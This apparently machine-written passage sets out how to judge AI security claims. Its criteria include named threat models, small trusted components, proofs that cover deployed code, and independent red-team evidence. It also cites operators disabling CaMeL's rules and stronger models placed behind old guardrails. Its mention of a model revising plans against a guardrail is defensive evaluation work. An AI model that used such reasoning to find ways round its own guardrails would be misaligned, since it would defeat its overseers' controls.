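A safety claim deserves more initial confidence if it names the attackers it covers and the parts that people must trust, and if those parts are few and simple enough to check. Critics can examine the trusted parts that Shkolnikov lists. A claim of "eliminating the risks caused by misalignment" is much harder to check because it doesn't specify what would count as a failure.

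A proof should raise trust more if it covers the code that people run, since much privacy software has failed to match its proofs. The work of Garby and colleagues has an advantage over CaMeL in this respect. But a proof adds little if its assumptions include the hardest part of the problem. For example, if a verifier depends on a correct model of how people respond to persuasion, the main question is whether that model is correct.

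Surviving attacks is stronger evidence that a design is safe if independent experts knew the design, had the money and time to attack it, and would have published a successful attack. The builders' own tests are weaker evidence, as the image defences broken in 2020 showed. Giving the same testers a similar system with a known flaw helps show how often they miss one. If they miss it half the time, the "1 time in 2" column of the table applies, however many hours they worked.

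Trust in a design should fall if operators are likely to switch its protection off. CaMeL's security rules can't protect a bank that disables them to get twice as much work done, so tests should use the settings that customers choose. Trust should also fall when a company puts a more capable model behind the same barrier, because earlier tests measured only what weaker models could find. To retest a guardrail, testers would need to let the new model revise its plans against the guardrail as many times as it could in real use.
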